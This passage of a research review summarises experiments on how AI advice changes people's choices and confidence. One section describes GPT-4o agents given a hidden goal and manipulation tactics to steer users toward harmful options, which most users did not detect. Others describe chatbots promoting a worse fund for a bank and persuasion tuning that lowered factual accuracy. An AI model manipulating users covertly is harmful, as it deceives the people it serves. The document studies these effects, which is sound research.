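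| Lay human adviser | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Neutrally presented chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot presented as the bank's | 90.0% | 35.2% |

The neutrally labelled chatbot, whose advice was still persuasive, raised the share of good choices by 23.6 percentage points or lowered it by 29.3, depending on which fund it promoted. In a smaller test, people who said they worked as financial advisers were more persuasive than the lay advisers when promoting the worse fund, reducing the share of good choices to 38.4%.

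Investors who used the bank's chatbot knew that another participant, playing the bank, would receive a bonus that depended on the investor's choice. This disclosure made no detectable difference. When the chatbot promoted the worse fund, 35.2% of investors still chose the better one, compared with 34.4% without the disclosure. The margin of error on this difference is about eight percentage points, so the disclosure may still have had a modest protective effect.

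The disclosure was also weak because investors didn't learn which fund would earn the bank its bonus. They could protect themselves only by discounting all the advice, good and bad. The bank label appeared together with the disclosure, so any extra trust in a bank could have cancelled out the suspicion the disclosure caused. A warning that named the fund the bank wanted to sell might work better, though Greubel and colleagues cite work by Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro in which labelling products as sponsored did not significantly reduce a chatbot's influence either.

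Being able to choose well alone gave people little protection against bad advice. Among people who invested at least 67 units, 87.7% chose the better fund without advice, but only 48.4% did when the neutrally presented chatbot promoted the worse one. Among people who invested less, 28.1% chose the better fund without advice, and 74.4% did when the chatbot promoted it. The gap between the two groups does not necessarily reflect skill, since many people may simply have picked the lower percentage fee, which works for large payments but not for small ones.

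Investors could not easily tell good advice from bad afterwards. On a five-point scale, their average satisfaction with the neutrally presented chatbot was 4.08 when it had promoted the better fund and 3.75 when it had promoted the worse one.

### Agents with a hidden goal

The quiz and the fund choice had no group whose AI simply tried to help. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) included one. The study randomly assigned 233 people to one of three chatbots, all based on GPT-4o. The first was instructed to give unbiased help. The second had a hidden goal, and its prompt awarded it 100 points for steering the person to a particular harmful option, 50 for any other harmful option and none for the best one. The third had the same goal plus a list of manipulation tactics from psychology, such as guilt trips and false urgency.

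Each participant considered three hypothetical situations, either purchases such as a fitness tracker or emotional problems such as a quarrel with a friend. Each situation had one option that the researchers designed to be best and three harmful ones. Participants rated all four, talked to the chatbot for at least ten turns, and rated them again. The researchers treated the highest-rated option as the participant's choice.

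| Change after the conversation | Neutral agent | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: moved to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Purchases: moved to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional problems: moved to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional problems: moved to the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

The paper's figures for purchases are inconsistent. Its abstract gives 35.8% for the neutral agent and 62.3% for the agent with a hidden goal, which would reduce the gap from 33 points to about 27, still a large difference.

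The researchers also counted people who switched from one harmful option to another, so a move to a harmful option is not always a loss of accuracy. The trial cannot show how much the neutral agent helped, because it had no group without a chatbot. It also had no agent that argued hard for the best option. Its harm figures therefore compare an AI that works against the user with one that works for the user, a wider contrast than in the other two experiments. The choices were hypothetical, so participants lost nothing by going along with the chatbot.

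The list of tactics did not significantly change how often people moved to a harmful option. Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden goal is enough to cause harm. Tactics may still matter, because the agent without the list could choose its own and, like the others, had a profile of the user's personality. In the purchase scenarios, 86.8% of people who talked to the agent with a hidden goal and no list described it as helpful, and only 13.2% mentioned signs of an ulterior motive. That share was 28.9% among people who talked to the agent with the list, so the list seems to have made the agent more conspicuous.

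### Is the harm larger than the help?

In both the quiz and the fund experiment, the AI's wrong advice lowered accuracy by more percentage points than its right advice raised it, partly because the tasks were easy. If 70% of people are right alone, right advice can add at most 30 points, while wrong advice can take away up to 70. As a share of the largest possible change, right advice had the bigger effect. In the quiz, Claude's right advice eliminated 41% of the errors people made alone, while its wrong advice eliminated 22% of their right answers. For the neutrally presented fund chatbot, the figures were 65% and 46%.

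When the researchers dropped the 12 quiz questions that more than 90% of people got right on their own, Claude's help rose to 15.3 points and its harm fell to 10.9. Harm had been larger than help on the full quiz, so removing the easy questions reversed the order without any change to the AI.

As with persuasive wording, whether such an adviser raises average accuracy depends on how often it argues for the right answer. For Claude's results on the full quiz, the break-even point is 15.1 ÷ (12.2 + 15.1), or about 55%. It is also about 55% for the neutrally presented fund chatbot, and about 68% for DeepSeek. If Claude had argued for the right answer 90% of the time, the same effects would have produced an average gain of 9.5 points, whereas an even split produces a loss of 1.5. These calculations assume that people respond to each piece of advice the same way however often the adviser is right,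 which is probably untrue. The fading influence in the quiz suggests that people discount an adviser after catching its errors, so a usually reliable one might do more damage when it is wrong.

### Does making a model more persuasive make it less truthful?

A company that only wants its model to be more convincing, whichever answer it defends, could still make it less accurate as a side effect. The largest body of evidence comes from *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, which reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. The researchers told each model which position to argue for. They measured how far people's agreement moved on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with people who had no persuasive conversation. They also rated the accuracy of 466,769 factual claims the models made,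 mostly using another AI with web search. On a sample of claims, its ratings closely matched those of professional fact-checkers.

The study measured people's opinions and whether the models' claims were true, but not whether anyone made a better or worse decision. Most political positions have no established correct answer to judge a decision against. The accuracy of the claims can't substitute for one, because a false claim can be used to support a sound conclusion.

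Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate, but several changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Telling models to focus on facts and evidence was the most persuasive of eight strategies. It moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to persuade. With this strategy, 62% of the claims made by a March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% with the other strategies. That version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower.

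The researchers also trained a second model to predict which of several draft replies would change a person's mind most, and sent only that draft. For the open-source models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points.

The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was, and models that made many claims tended to get more of them wrong. The false claims don't seem to have been persuasive because they were false. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, its claims became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. They therefore find some evidence that inaccuracy is a by-product of including more information.

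A model can be more persuasive without being less accurate. Among models the researchers had trained for conversation in the same way, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. Training models on examples of successful persuasive conversations improved accuracy by 4.9 points without significantly changing how persuasive they were. A developer who checks a model's claims before sending them might keep most of the persuasive effect, although the study did not test this. An AI tuned to convince decision-makers may give them more false reasons even when its recommendation is right, and they could use those reasons in later decisions.

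### Convincing advice that left donations unchanged

People can also find an AI convincing without acting differently. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Participants decided alone, after a live chat with another person, or after a chat with GPT-5.5. The final sample of 572 people included about 150 human advisers.

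Participants rated the AI's advice 0.91 standard deviations more convincing than the human advice, which puts the average AI adviser above roughly four-fifths of the human ones. They also rated the AI as more rational and trustworthy. Yet average donations were £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 with no advice, and none of the differences between these averages was statistically significant.

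This is only weak evidence that AI advice has no effect on donations compared with deciding alone. The data were about 2.4 times as likely if advice had no effect as if it had one. The margin of error on the difference in donations is nearly £6, so AI advice could have reduced them by as much as £10. Unlike people who decided alone, people in the two advice groups also stated a provisional amount before the chat, which may have made them reluctant to change it.

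The most likely reason for the contrast with the quiz and the fund choice is that GPT-5.5 wasn't told which answer to argue for. Its prompt described the decision and asked it to stay on topic. When Maier and colleagues put the donation question directly to the model, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversations with participants, however, it suggested an amount about two-thirds of the time, and the average suggestion was £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. It endorsed what the participant was inclined to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers, so it had little chance to change people's decisions, however convincing they found it.

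## Which other features of wording change decisions?

The way an AI phrases its advice can change what people do, even when it isn't trying to persuade them. In the experiments below, people followed advice more often when it told them what to do than when it described the same risk, and they changed their minds more often when the AI tied its argument to their own lives. Tone made less difference. Most of these experiments recorded only what people chose, so they show that wording influences decisions but not whether it makes them more accurate.

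### Instructions and descriptions

An AI that detects a risk of violence can advise the user to call the police, or it can report the risk and leave the response to the user. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) compared these two kinds of advice in a 2021 experiment with 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts. Participants responded to eight calls to an invented crisis hotline, each about a man in a mental health emergency. They could send medical help or call the police, and their instructions were to call the police only if they thought the man might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied whether the call summary described him as Black or white and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

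One group decided without AI. The others got advice from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, in either an unbiased version or one that recommended calling the police more often for Black and Muslim men. Creating the biased version took only 2,000 short training sentences. Some participants received the advice as an instruction ("you should call for police help"). Others instead saw a flag for risk of violence on the same calls, and no flag on calls where the instruction would have been to send medical help.

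The study reports its results as odds ratios, where a ratio of 1 means no difference. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so someone with a 40% chance of calling the police has odds of 40 to 60, or 0.67. An odds ratio of 1.54 multiplies those odds by 1.54, giving 1.03, or a chance of about 51%. The same ratio would raise a 10% chance to only about 15%.

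| Odds ratio for calling the police | No AI | Biased AI, instruction | Biased AI, flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, Black men compared with white men | 0.84 | 1.54 | 1.12 |
| Clinicians, Muslim men compared with men of unstated religion | 0.85 | 1.49 | 0.79 |
| Non-experts, Black men compared with white men | 1.10 | 1.55 | 1.02 |
| Non-experts, Muslim men compared with men of unstated religion | 0.73 | 1.72 | 0.83 |

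When the biased AI told people to call the police, their odds of doing so rose by a factor of 2.82 among clinicians and 3.82 among non-experts. When it used flags instead, it had no detectable effect on either group (odds ratios of 0.87 and 0.99). Only the four odds ratios for the biased instruction differ significantly from 1.

The flag clearly reduced the AI's influence, but the evidence that it prevented racial bias is weaker. For clinicians judging Black men, the margins of error around 1.54 and 1.12 overlap heavily, so the true difference between the instruction and the flag could be small.

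The unbiased AI's advice also had less effect when it came as flags rather than instructions. Its flags had no detectable effect on non-experts, although its instructions nearly tripled their odds of calling the police. Clinicians responded to the unbiased flags (odds ratio 1.57), which might mean that they could tell the better AI from the worse one. Adam and colleagues suggest another possible explanation, that the biased AI raised so many flags that clinicians found it unreasonable to act on them all. The study doesn't show which explanation is right, because it measured choices and bias but didn't score responses as right or wrong.

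The comparison also changed more than the wording. On calls without a police recommendation, people who got instructions were explicitly advised to send medical help, while people who got flags saw no message. Some of the instructions' stronger effect may therefore have come from these extra messages.

### Tone

*Do Expressions Change Decisions?* (Okoso, Yang and Baba, 2025) varied the tone of AI explanations while keeping their content fixed. One explanation concerned a 51-year-old arrested for drink-driving. The neutral version said the person had a low risk of reoffending, and the humorous one described someone "more into knitting than committing crimes". The other tones were formal, authoritative and, depending on the task, casual or romantic.

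Each online participant either rated how much they wanted to see invented films, stated their views on controversies such as school uniforms, or predicted defendants' risk of reoffending on a ten-point scale. Participants judged the same cases three times, first without an explanation, then with a neutral one, and finally with one in an assigned tone. A comparison group read neutral explanations in both the second and third rounds, so the researchers could separate the effect of tone from the effect of answering again.

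| Task | Participants | Overall effect of tone on choices | Differences between users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 292 | None detected (p = 0.18) | Older people gave higher ratings after formal text and lower ones after romantic text. The effect of tone also differed by gender (p = 0.047). |
| Opinions | 338 | Agreement depended on tone (p = 0.002) because humour lowered it | None detected |
| Reoffending | 215 | None detected (p = 0.95) | The effect of tone differed by gender (p = 0.013). Women's predictions tended to change more after authoritative text. |

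In the opinion task, the AI always argued in favour of the proposal, and the humorous version moved people away from it. Okoso and colleagues think the jokes made the argument less credible. Authoritative and formal versions produced no more agreement than neutral ones, which fits the finding that persuasive explanations of a fixed answer had no benefit.

There is limited support for the paper's conclusion that tone influences older people more. Age was significantly related to choices only in the film task, where it accounted for about a tenth of the variation in how people responded to formal or romantic text. None of the correlations with personality traits was significant. The researchers tested many combinations of trait, tone and task, in groups as small as 35 people, so the differences between users need confirmation.

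Reading the neutral version first may also have hidden some effects. By the time participants saw the authoritative version, they already knew its content and had answered twice. Someone who reads only an authoritative explanation might respond differently. In the reoffending task, the researchers measured how far predictions moved in either direction, not whether they became more accurate.

### Arguments fitted to the reader

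A chatbot that knows its user can adapt its manner or its arguments. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) tested both with 240 Americans who had invested in shares. Participants ranked three unnamed drug companies as long-term investments, discussed them with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and ranked them again. The researchers gave the model one of the six possible rankings to defend, regardless of what the participant thought. This was directed persuasion, but the companies were comparably attractive, so no ranking was correct and the experiment could measure influence but not accuracy.

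Personalized style matched the participant's personality. For example, the model used exclamation marks and emojis with a very extraverted person. Personalized context tied every argument to something in the participant's life, such as their job, income or household, and drew on their values. Each participant got one kind of personalization, both or neither. The recommendation, the company data and the order of the argument stayed the same.

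With context, 59.2% of people changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% without it (odds ratio 2.76). Context also roughly doubled the odds of moving further towards the AI's ranking (odds ratio 2.04). With personalized style, 53.3% changed their ranking, compared with 40.8% without it, but this difference was not significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

This doesn't show that style is harmless, because participants noticed personalized style much less than personalized context. They rated on seven-point scales how much the AI tailored its advice and its manner to them. Personalized context raised the advice rating by 2.2 points, whereas personalized style raised the manner rating by only 0.5. Context may also have changed the substance of the arguments and not just their presentation. Someone close to retirement has a reason to care about volatile shares, so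 an argument that mentions their age can raise a relevant consideration.

People who received personalized context reported that the AI had influenced them more (5.20 compared with 4.46 out of 7), but noticing the influence didn't stop it. They did not rate the AI as more correct, trustworthy or intelligent, so a company that measured only user satisfaction would miss this influence.

The effect on actual investments could be smaller than the effect on rankings. Participants also rated how likely they were to invest in each company, from 0 to 100. After the conversation, the rating of the AI's first choice had risen by about 27 points relative to that of its last choice, with or without personalized context. Rahman and colleagues also used hypothetical decisions, so nobody lost money by following the AI.

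### Plain answers and questions to reflect on

An assistant can also ask questions instead of recommending anything. The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a British research organisation, compared this approach with ordinary answers in *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025). The trial included 3,793 British and American adults and used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model. One group had no AI, a second could consult the chatbot if they wished, and two more had to send it at least one message before answering. The chatbot responded normally to one of these last two groups. With the other, it was prompted to ask open-ended questions that would help people reach their own conclusions.

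The trial tested four known biases by changing a detail that should not affect the decision:

- **Sunk cost:** Participants had booked a hotel room for a club meeting when a better room became available free. Some had already paid a $300 fee and others only a $30 deposit, neither of it refundable.
- **Outcome bias:** A taxi driver had taken the route with the better punctuality record. Some participants read that the passenger caught the flight, others that the passenger missed it.
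- **Anchoring:** Participants estimated how many babies are born in the US each day after seeing a supposedly random number, either 100 or 50,000.
- **Decoy effect:** Participants chose between a cheap online magazine subscription and an expensive bundle of print and online access. Some also saw a print-only option at the same price as the bundle.

The table shows how much the irrelevant detail shifted people's answers. A smaller number means less bias.

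| Bias | No AI | Plain answers | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | 29 points | 16 points | 24 points |
| Outcome bias | 32 points | 10 points | 25 points |
| Anchoring (median estimate) | 24,000 births | 2,000 births | 20,000 births |
| Decoy effect | 10 points | 30 points | 17 points |

Plain answers from the chatbot significantly reduced three biases and enlarged the decoy effect. Its questions did not significantly reduce any of them and seem to have made one decision worse. Among people who had paid only the $30 deposit, about 30% kept the hotel room after the questions, compared with 23% without AI.

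The anchoring task had a correct answer of about 9,900, although BIT scored the anchor's effect and not accuracy. Without AI, the typical estimate was about 600 after a low anchor and 24,000 after a high one. Judging by the trial's figures, plain answers from the AI brought the typical estimate close to the correct number in both cases. Questions from the AI couldn't supply that number, which most participants did not know.

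BIT suggests that plain answers may have failed because the advice itself was poor. In its user tests, when only two subscriptions were on offer, Gemini sometimes described the expensive one as a pricing trick and recommended the cheap one. When the decoy was present, Gemini identified the trick but still recommended the bundle that the decoy was meant to sell.

Uneven dropout makes all these results less certain. Among people without AI, 94% finished, compared with 70% of those who got plain answers and 65% of those who got questions. The people who left differed from those who stayed, and BIT calculates that in the worst case this could shrink or reverse some of the effects. The two chatbots also differed in more than wording, since only one of them gave answers.

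### "20% wrong" and "80% correct"

*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested whether it matters if a description of an AI's reliability, shown before any advice, mentions errors or successes. Unlike the four studies above, it measured accuracy.

The 175 participants, all university students, classified images of invented tissue samples as healthy or diseased, according to which of two cell colours was more common. Each of the first 60 samples came with an AI label. The label was wrong for ten of them (16.7%), all with the same 40/60 mix of dark and light cells. Beforehand, some students read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, some read that 80% were correct, and some read nothing about its accuracy.

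| What students read | Errors when the AI was wrong | Accuracy on all 60 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 20% wrong | 13% | about 96% |
| 80% correct | 20% | about 96% |
| Nothing about accuracy | 29% | about 94% |

The task had only two possible answers, so every error students made on the ten samples the AI got wrong matched the AI's answer and counted as overreliance. The warning about errors seems to have reduced overreliance without making students reject correct advice. But people can do this task almost perfectly alone, so correct advice could help them only a little. A warning might do more harm on a task where users need the AI's help.

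Only the group that read "20% wrong" did significantly better than the group that read nothing, and only in the second half of the samples with wrong advice. The difference between the "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups was far from significant, so the table doesn't establish that the first wording works better. Vicente and Matute cite two earlier studies of the same contrast, only one of which found a difference. The safer conclusion is that telling people the AI makes mistakes can help, and that stating the error rate may be slightly better than stating the success rate.

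A vaguer warning, that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes, had mixed results. In a second experiment with 198 people, it reduced errors on samples the AI got wrong from about 30% to 17%. In a third, with 243 people, the error rates on these samples were 32% with the warning and 35% without it, compared with 4% among people who had no AI.

The warning may have had a delayed benefit in the third experiment. After the researchers switched the AI off, people who had read no warning still repeated its mistake on 24% of the relevant samples, compared with 15% for people who had read the warning. The 15% rate was not significantly different from the 6% rate among people who had never used the AI.

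### How much room does the wording leave?

These effects may all depend on how much room the wording leaves for the reader's own judgment. Adam and colleagues explain their result by saying that flags gave people enough leeway to correct the AI. A stated error rate could work similarly, by reminding people that they may need to overrule the advice.

Wording that leaves people more room for their own judgment helps only if that judgment is good enough. On the tissue samples, unaided people were right about 97% of the time and the AI 83%, so anything that made people more independent was likely to help. Most people's guesses about daily births were far off, and the plain answer helped them more than questions did. Wording that leaves room for judgment therefore has the same kind of break-even point as persuasive wording. It prevents some errors that the AI would have caused, but also some corrections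 that people would have accepted.

This explanation doesn't cover every result. GPT-5.4 regularly reminded all the investors that the decision was theirs, yet personalized context still changed more rankings, probably because people give more weight to arguments about their own circumstances. Humour probably reduced agreement by making the AI seem less credible rather than by inviting people to think for themselves.

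*It Matters How You Say It* (2026) also suggests that wording affects accuracy through more than one mechanism. It compared eight rhetorical patterns in a fact-checking task. The two that improved accuracy most were "Oracle", which gave direct answers, and a pattern that used scaffolded explanations. Adversarial patterns also improved accuracy, apparently by provoking people to examine the claims more closely. Room for judgment alone would not explain why both direct and adversarial answers helped. People often did not prefer the patterns that helped them most.

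A direct test would present the same right and wrong advice as either an instruction or a description, keep the messages equally visible, and score people's final answers. It would also include some tasks that people do better than the AI and some that they do worse. None of these experiments did all of that, so room for judgment is a plausible explanation for some of the effects but not an established common cause.

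## How does AI advice change people's confidence?

AI advice usually makes people more confident, whether or not it makes them more accurate. In one experiment, people who could consult an AI that was nearly always wrong gave correct answers about a third as often as people working alone, but were two and a half times as confident. People also trust an AI's answer more when its explanation is longer or sounds more certain. Advice that contradicts people may lower their confidence, although the evidence for this is more limited.

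### Giving up "I don't know"

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether AI advice changes people's willingness to decline a question when they doubt that they know the answer. In five experiments, the researchers asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated *Momo*. Participants could always say "I don't know" or leave the answer blank. The researchers randomly gave some of them access to Step 3.5 Flash, a language model that got these questions wrong almost every time.

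In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36% of the questions, compared with 6% for people who could consult it. The live model sometimes failed to respond, so the second experiment used recorded wrong answers. The rates were then 44% without AI and 3% with it. The other three experiments also paid some participants 10 cents for each right answer and charged them 10 cents for each wrong one, with no penalty for declining. In the fifth experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically.

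| Experiment | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Right, no AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third, no payment for accuracy | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Third, payment | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Fourth, no payment | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Fourth, payment | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Fifth, no payment | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Fifth, payment | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

In the fourth experiment, without payment, people got 40% of the questions wrong on their own and 87% wrong with AI. People refused to answer less often with AI, which accounts for 30 of the 47 extra points. The other 17 match the fall in right answers, so the AI must have led some people to answer wrongly when they would have been right on their own.

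Only the third experiment measured confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100. Without payment, average confidence was 29.6 for people working alone and 75.9 for people with AI. If we treat these ratings as probabilities, the over-under index rises from about +0.02 (almost no overconfidence) to +0.66 (a great deal). This estimate is rough because participants rated their confidence after every question, including those they declined to answer. Asking about confidence may also have encouraged guessing, which would explain why people without AI declined less often in this experiment than in the others.

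Paying people for accuracy barely changed the confidence of those with AI, which was 75.9 without payment and 73.5 with it. Payment raised their accuracy by five to seven points in each experiment. They also consulted the AI less when paid for accuracy, on about 4.5 of the six questions in the fourth experiment instead of 5.3. In the fourth and fifth experiments, they declined to answer more often when paid for accuracy, but still far less often than people without AI.

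When the reward and the penalty are equal, answering makes money on average only if a person is more likely to be right than wrong. Someone who is 73.5% confident would therefore expect to gain by answering. But paid participants with AI in the third experiment were right on 17% of questions and wrong on about 81%, which works out to an average loss of about 38 cents. People without AI lost about 8 cents, and anyone who declined all six questions would have lost nothing.

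### Why test people with a bad adviser?

Replacing "I don't know" with a reliable adviser's answer is usually sensible. If the AI had been good, people saying "I don't know" less often could have meant either that they had stopped monitoring their own uncertainty or that they had reasonably decided to delegate. Marcoccia and colleagues chose questions that the AI got wrong to rule out the second explanation.

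The experiments show how much misplaced confidence can harm decisions, but they don't show that people were unreasonable to feel it. Participants had no reason to know that the questions were chosen so that the AI would get them wrong, and someone whose chatbot is usually right has grounds to expect another right answer.

The results also can't show how often AI advice does harm in everyday use. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash often answered the same questions correctly, although all three failed on the hardest one, about the vehicle a character drives in an Italian comedy. If an AI is right 90% of the time, people would mostly benefit from answering instead of saying "I don't know". The researchers did not test whether such an accurate AI reduces "I don't know" answers as sharply, and all their questions were about films.

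### Judging an AI by its explanation

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, found that people mostly can't tell from the text when an AI is guessing, which makes it harder for them to protect themselves from bad answers. The 301 American participants each read a language model's answers to 40 questions and estimated the probability that each answer was right. These estimates measure confidence in the AI, whereas the film experiments measured people's confidence in their own final answers.

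GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, an older Google model, answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia. The researchers recorded each model's internal confidence, which participants never saw. They measured it as the probability the model assigned to its chosen option for exam questions, and as the probability it gave when asked whether its own answer was true for trivia.

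The table compares people's estimates with the models' internal confidence. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence ratings, weighted by group size. Separation is how often a randomly chosen right answer got a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 50% is chance.

| Measure | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | Small GPT-4o |
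|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, model's internal confidence | 10 points | 15 points | 14 points |
| Calibration error, people reading ordinary explanations | 26 points | 29 points | 17 points |
| Calibration error, people reading wording matched to the model's confidence | 15 points | 23 points | 11 points |
| Separation, model's internal confidence | 75% | 75% | 78% |
| Separation, people reading ordinary explanations | 59% | 60% | 59% |
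| Separation, people reading matched wording | 69% | 65% | 69% |

People who read ordinary explanations were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models' internal confidence was much more informative. On the exam questions, people's errors came mainly from overconfidence in the AI. The evidence of overconfidence is weaker on trivia, where people's calibration error was close to the model's own. The researchers also picked a disproportionate number of questions on which the models were unsure. The small GPT-4o was right on 85% of a larger trivia sample but only 63% of the selected questions, so someone who correctly judged the model's general accuracy would have looked overconfident.

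One group of participants saw explanations that varied in length and stated certainty. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while the briefest responses gave only the answer and the model's level of certainty. Participants trusted the long explanations most and the briefest responses least. But they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones with long explanations (54%) than with the briefest responses (57%).

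Length might therefore raise confidence more reliably than a forceful style, because persuasive wording had no clear effect on calibration when Marusich and colleagues compared texts of similar length. Length could also be one reason why people agreed with Claude more often than with the human persuaders, who wrote much shorter messages, in Liu and colleagues' quiz.

Stated certainty also had a strong effect. People gave their lowest estimates when the model wrote that it was "not sure", higher ones for "somewhat sure" and the highest for "sure". To estimate what would happen if a model's words matched its internal confidence, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings where the two happened to match. This produced the better figures in the table. They chose the cut-offs between the three phrases using the same data, so the figures may somewhat overstate the improvement. For GPT-3.5, however,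 the average across all possible cut-offs was still better than the result with ordinary explanations.

Better calibration did not lead to better decisions. On the exam questions, participants also chose an answer themselves, and they were no more accurate when the wording matched the model's confidence. Each question had four options, so someone who recognises that the AI is probably wrong still has to find the right answer among the other three. When participants chose a different answer from the AI's, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI was right on 39% of those questions.

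People who already know more about a subject may benefit more from AI advice. *Knowing (not) to know* reports two paid experiments in which explanations of how an AI reached its predictions brought experts' confidence closer to their actual performance. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports an experiment in which people made better decisions when the AI's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones more sharply.

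### Self-confidence drifts towards the AI's

An AI's stated confidence can also change how sure people feel about judgments they make without it. When two people work together, their confidence levels tend to converge, which psychologists call confidence alignment. *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the same happens with AI. The study asked 270 Americans to predict whether people in census records earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants judged 40 cases alone, then 40 with an AI, then 40 more alone. The AI was right on 80% of its cases and displayed a confidence level for each, averaging 80.4%.

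In the middle stage, when the AI was present, participants still gave their own prediction and confidence before they saw the AI's, so any effect on their confidence rating came from the confidence levels the AI had displayed on earlier cases. The gap between participants' average confidence and the AI's shrank by about 0.4 standard deviations in this stage, and it was still about 0.3 smaller after the AI was removed. Participants' own accuracy stayed at about 64%. This change in confidence was similar whether the AI advised them, shared the decision or made it while they watched, but it was weaker when they learned after each case whether they had been right.

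If people's confidence changes but their skill doesn't, their calibration has to change. For example, three hypothetical people might each be right 64% of the time, and working with an AI that is 80% confident might move each person's confidence halfway to 80%.

| Confidence before | Confidence after | Over-under index before | Over-under index after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 75% | +0.06 | +0.11 |
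| 90% | 85% | +0.26 | +0.21 |
| 56% | 68% | −0.08 | +0.04 |

The person who starts at 70% is already slightly overconfident and becomes more so. The person who starts at 90% improves, because the AI is less confident than they are. The underconfident person also ends up closer to the truth, but moving all the way to 80% would have made them overconfident by 0.16, a larger error than they started with. Even when the AI's confidence perfectly matches its own accuracy, it can mislead people, because it reflects the AI's skill and not theirs.

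Most participants resembled the person who starts at 70%. In the middle stage, 201 of the 270 were overconfident but less confident than the AI. Another 25 were more confident than the AI, and 44 were underconfident. Among the 201, those closest to the AI's confidence had the worst calibration. This is almost a matter of arithmetic, because their confidence lay between their own accuracy and the AI's confidence, so those closer to the AI's confidence tended to be further from their own accuracy.

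The experiment doesn't fully establish that people were copying the AI's confidence. It had no group that worked without AI throughout, and the AI's average confidence was the same for everyone. Most participants started below that average of 80%, so if practice made them more confident, it would also have brought them closer to the AI. Li and colleagues point out that some people who started above the AI's level became less confident, which practice wouldn't explain. But unusually high scores tend to fall when people are measured again, with or without an AI. A better test would give some participants an AI with an average confidence of 60%.

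Other evidence suggests that showing people how certain an AI is can lower their confidence as well as raise it. In *The Effect of AI Advice on Human Confidence in Decision-Making*, 458 people classified images. AI advice could make them more overconfident, but showing them how certain the AI was reduced this effect. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), an AI that sometimes withheld its advice had no detectable effect on people's confidence in their own first answers.

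Self-confidence also affects whether people take advice. Takayanagi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, asked 121 people to predict share prices from short summaries of company calls, then showed them an AI's prediction. When the AI disagreed with them, people switched to its answer 42.3% of the time if they had been relatively unsure and 23.2% if they had been relatively confident. An AI that makes people surer of their own judgment could therefore make them less willing to accept its corrections. In Li and colleagues' experiment, people with worse-calibrated confidence rejected correct advice more often and made less accurate final decisions. These correlations were modest and don't show that the drift in confidence caused the errors.

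### When the AI disagrees

In the film experiments, people did not have to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's, and many probably had no firm opinion for it to contradict. Leily Soleimanof and Derrick Neufeld of Ivey Business School studied people who had to commit first, in an experiment with 440 participants published in *Decision Support Systems* in August 2026. Each participant talked briefly with another player, decided how much money to give them, and predicted how much the other player had given in return. Participants then rated their confidence, saw an estimate labelled as coming from an AI, and made a final prediction (Salvador, 2026, *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions*).

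The researchers always set the estimate above or below the participant's own prediction, and no AI had analysed the conversation. Participants' confidence fell afterwards, especially among those who rejected the advice. Someone could therefore give the same answer as before but feel less sure of it. *Algorithm Aversion* (2025), an earlier conference paper by the same researchers, also reports that AI advice can lower confidence.

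Every group in the experiment received advice, so some of the fall in confidence could have come from thinking about the question twice. The larger fall among people who rejected the advice is also hard to interpret, because participants chose whether to reject it. Those who did may have been more confident to begin with, and so had more confidence to lose. Among people whose confidence matched their accuracy, 48% of the less confident moved towards the advice, compared with 14% of the more confident.

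A fall in confidence can make people better calibrated. Someone who is 85% sure of their answers but right only 60% of the time would be better calibrated at 75%. The fall would do harm if it led people to abandon good judgments or spend time rechecking answers they had good reason to trust.

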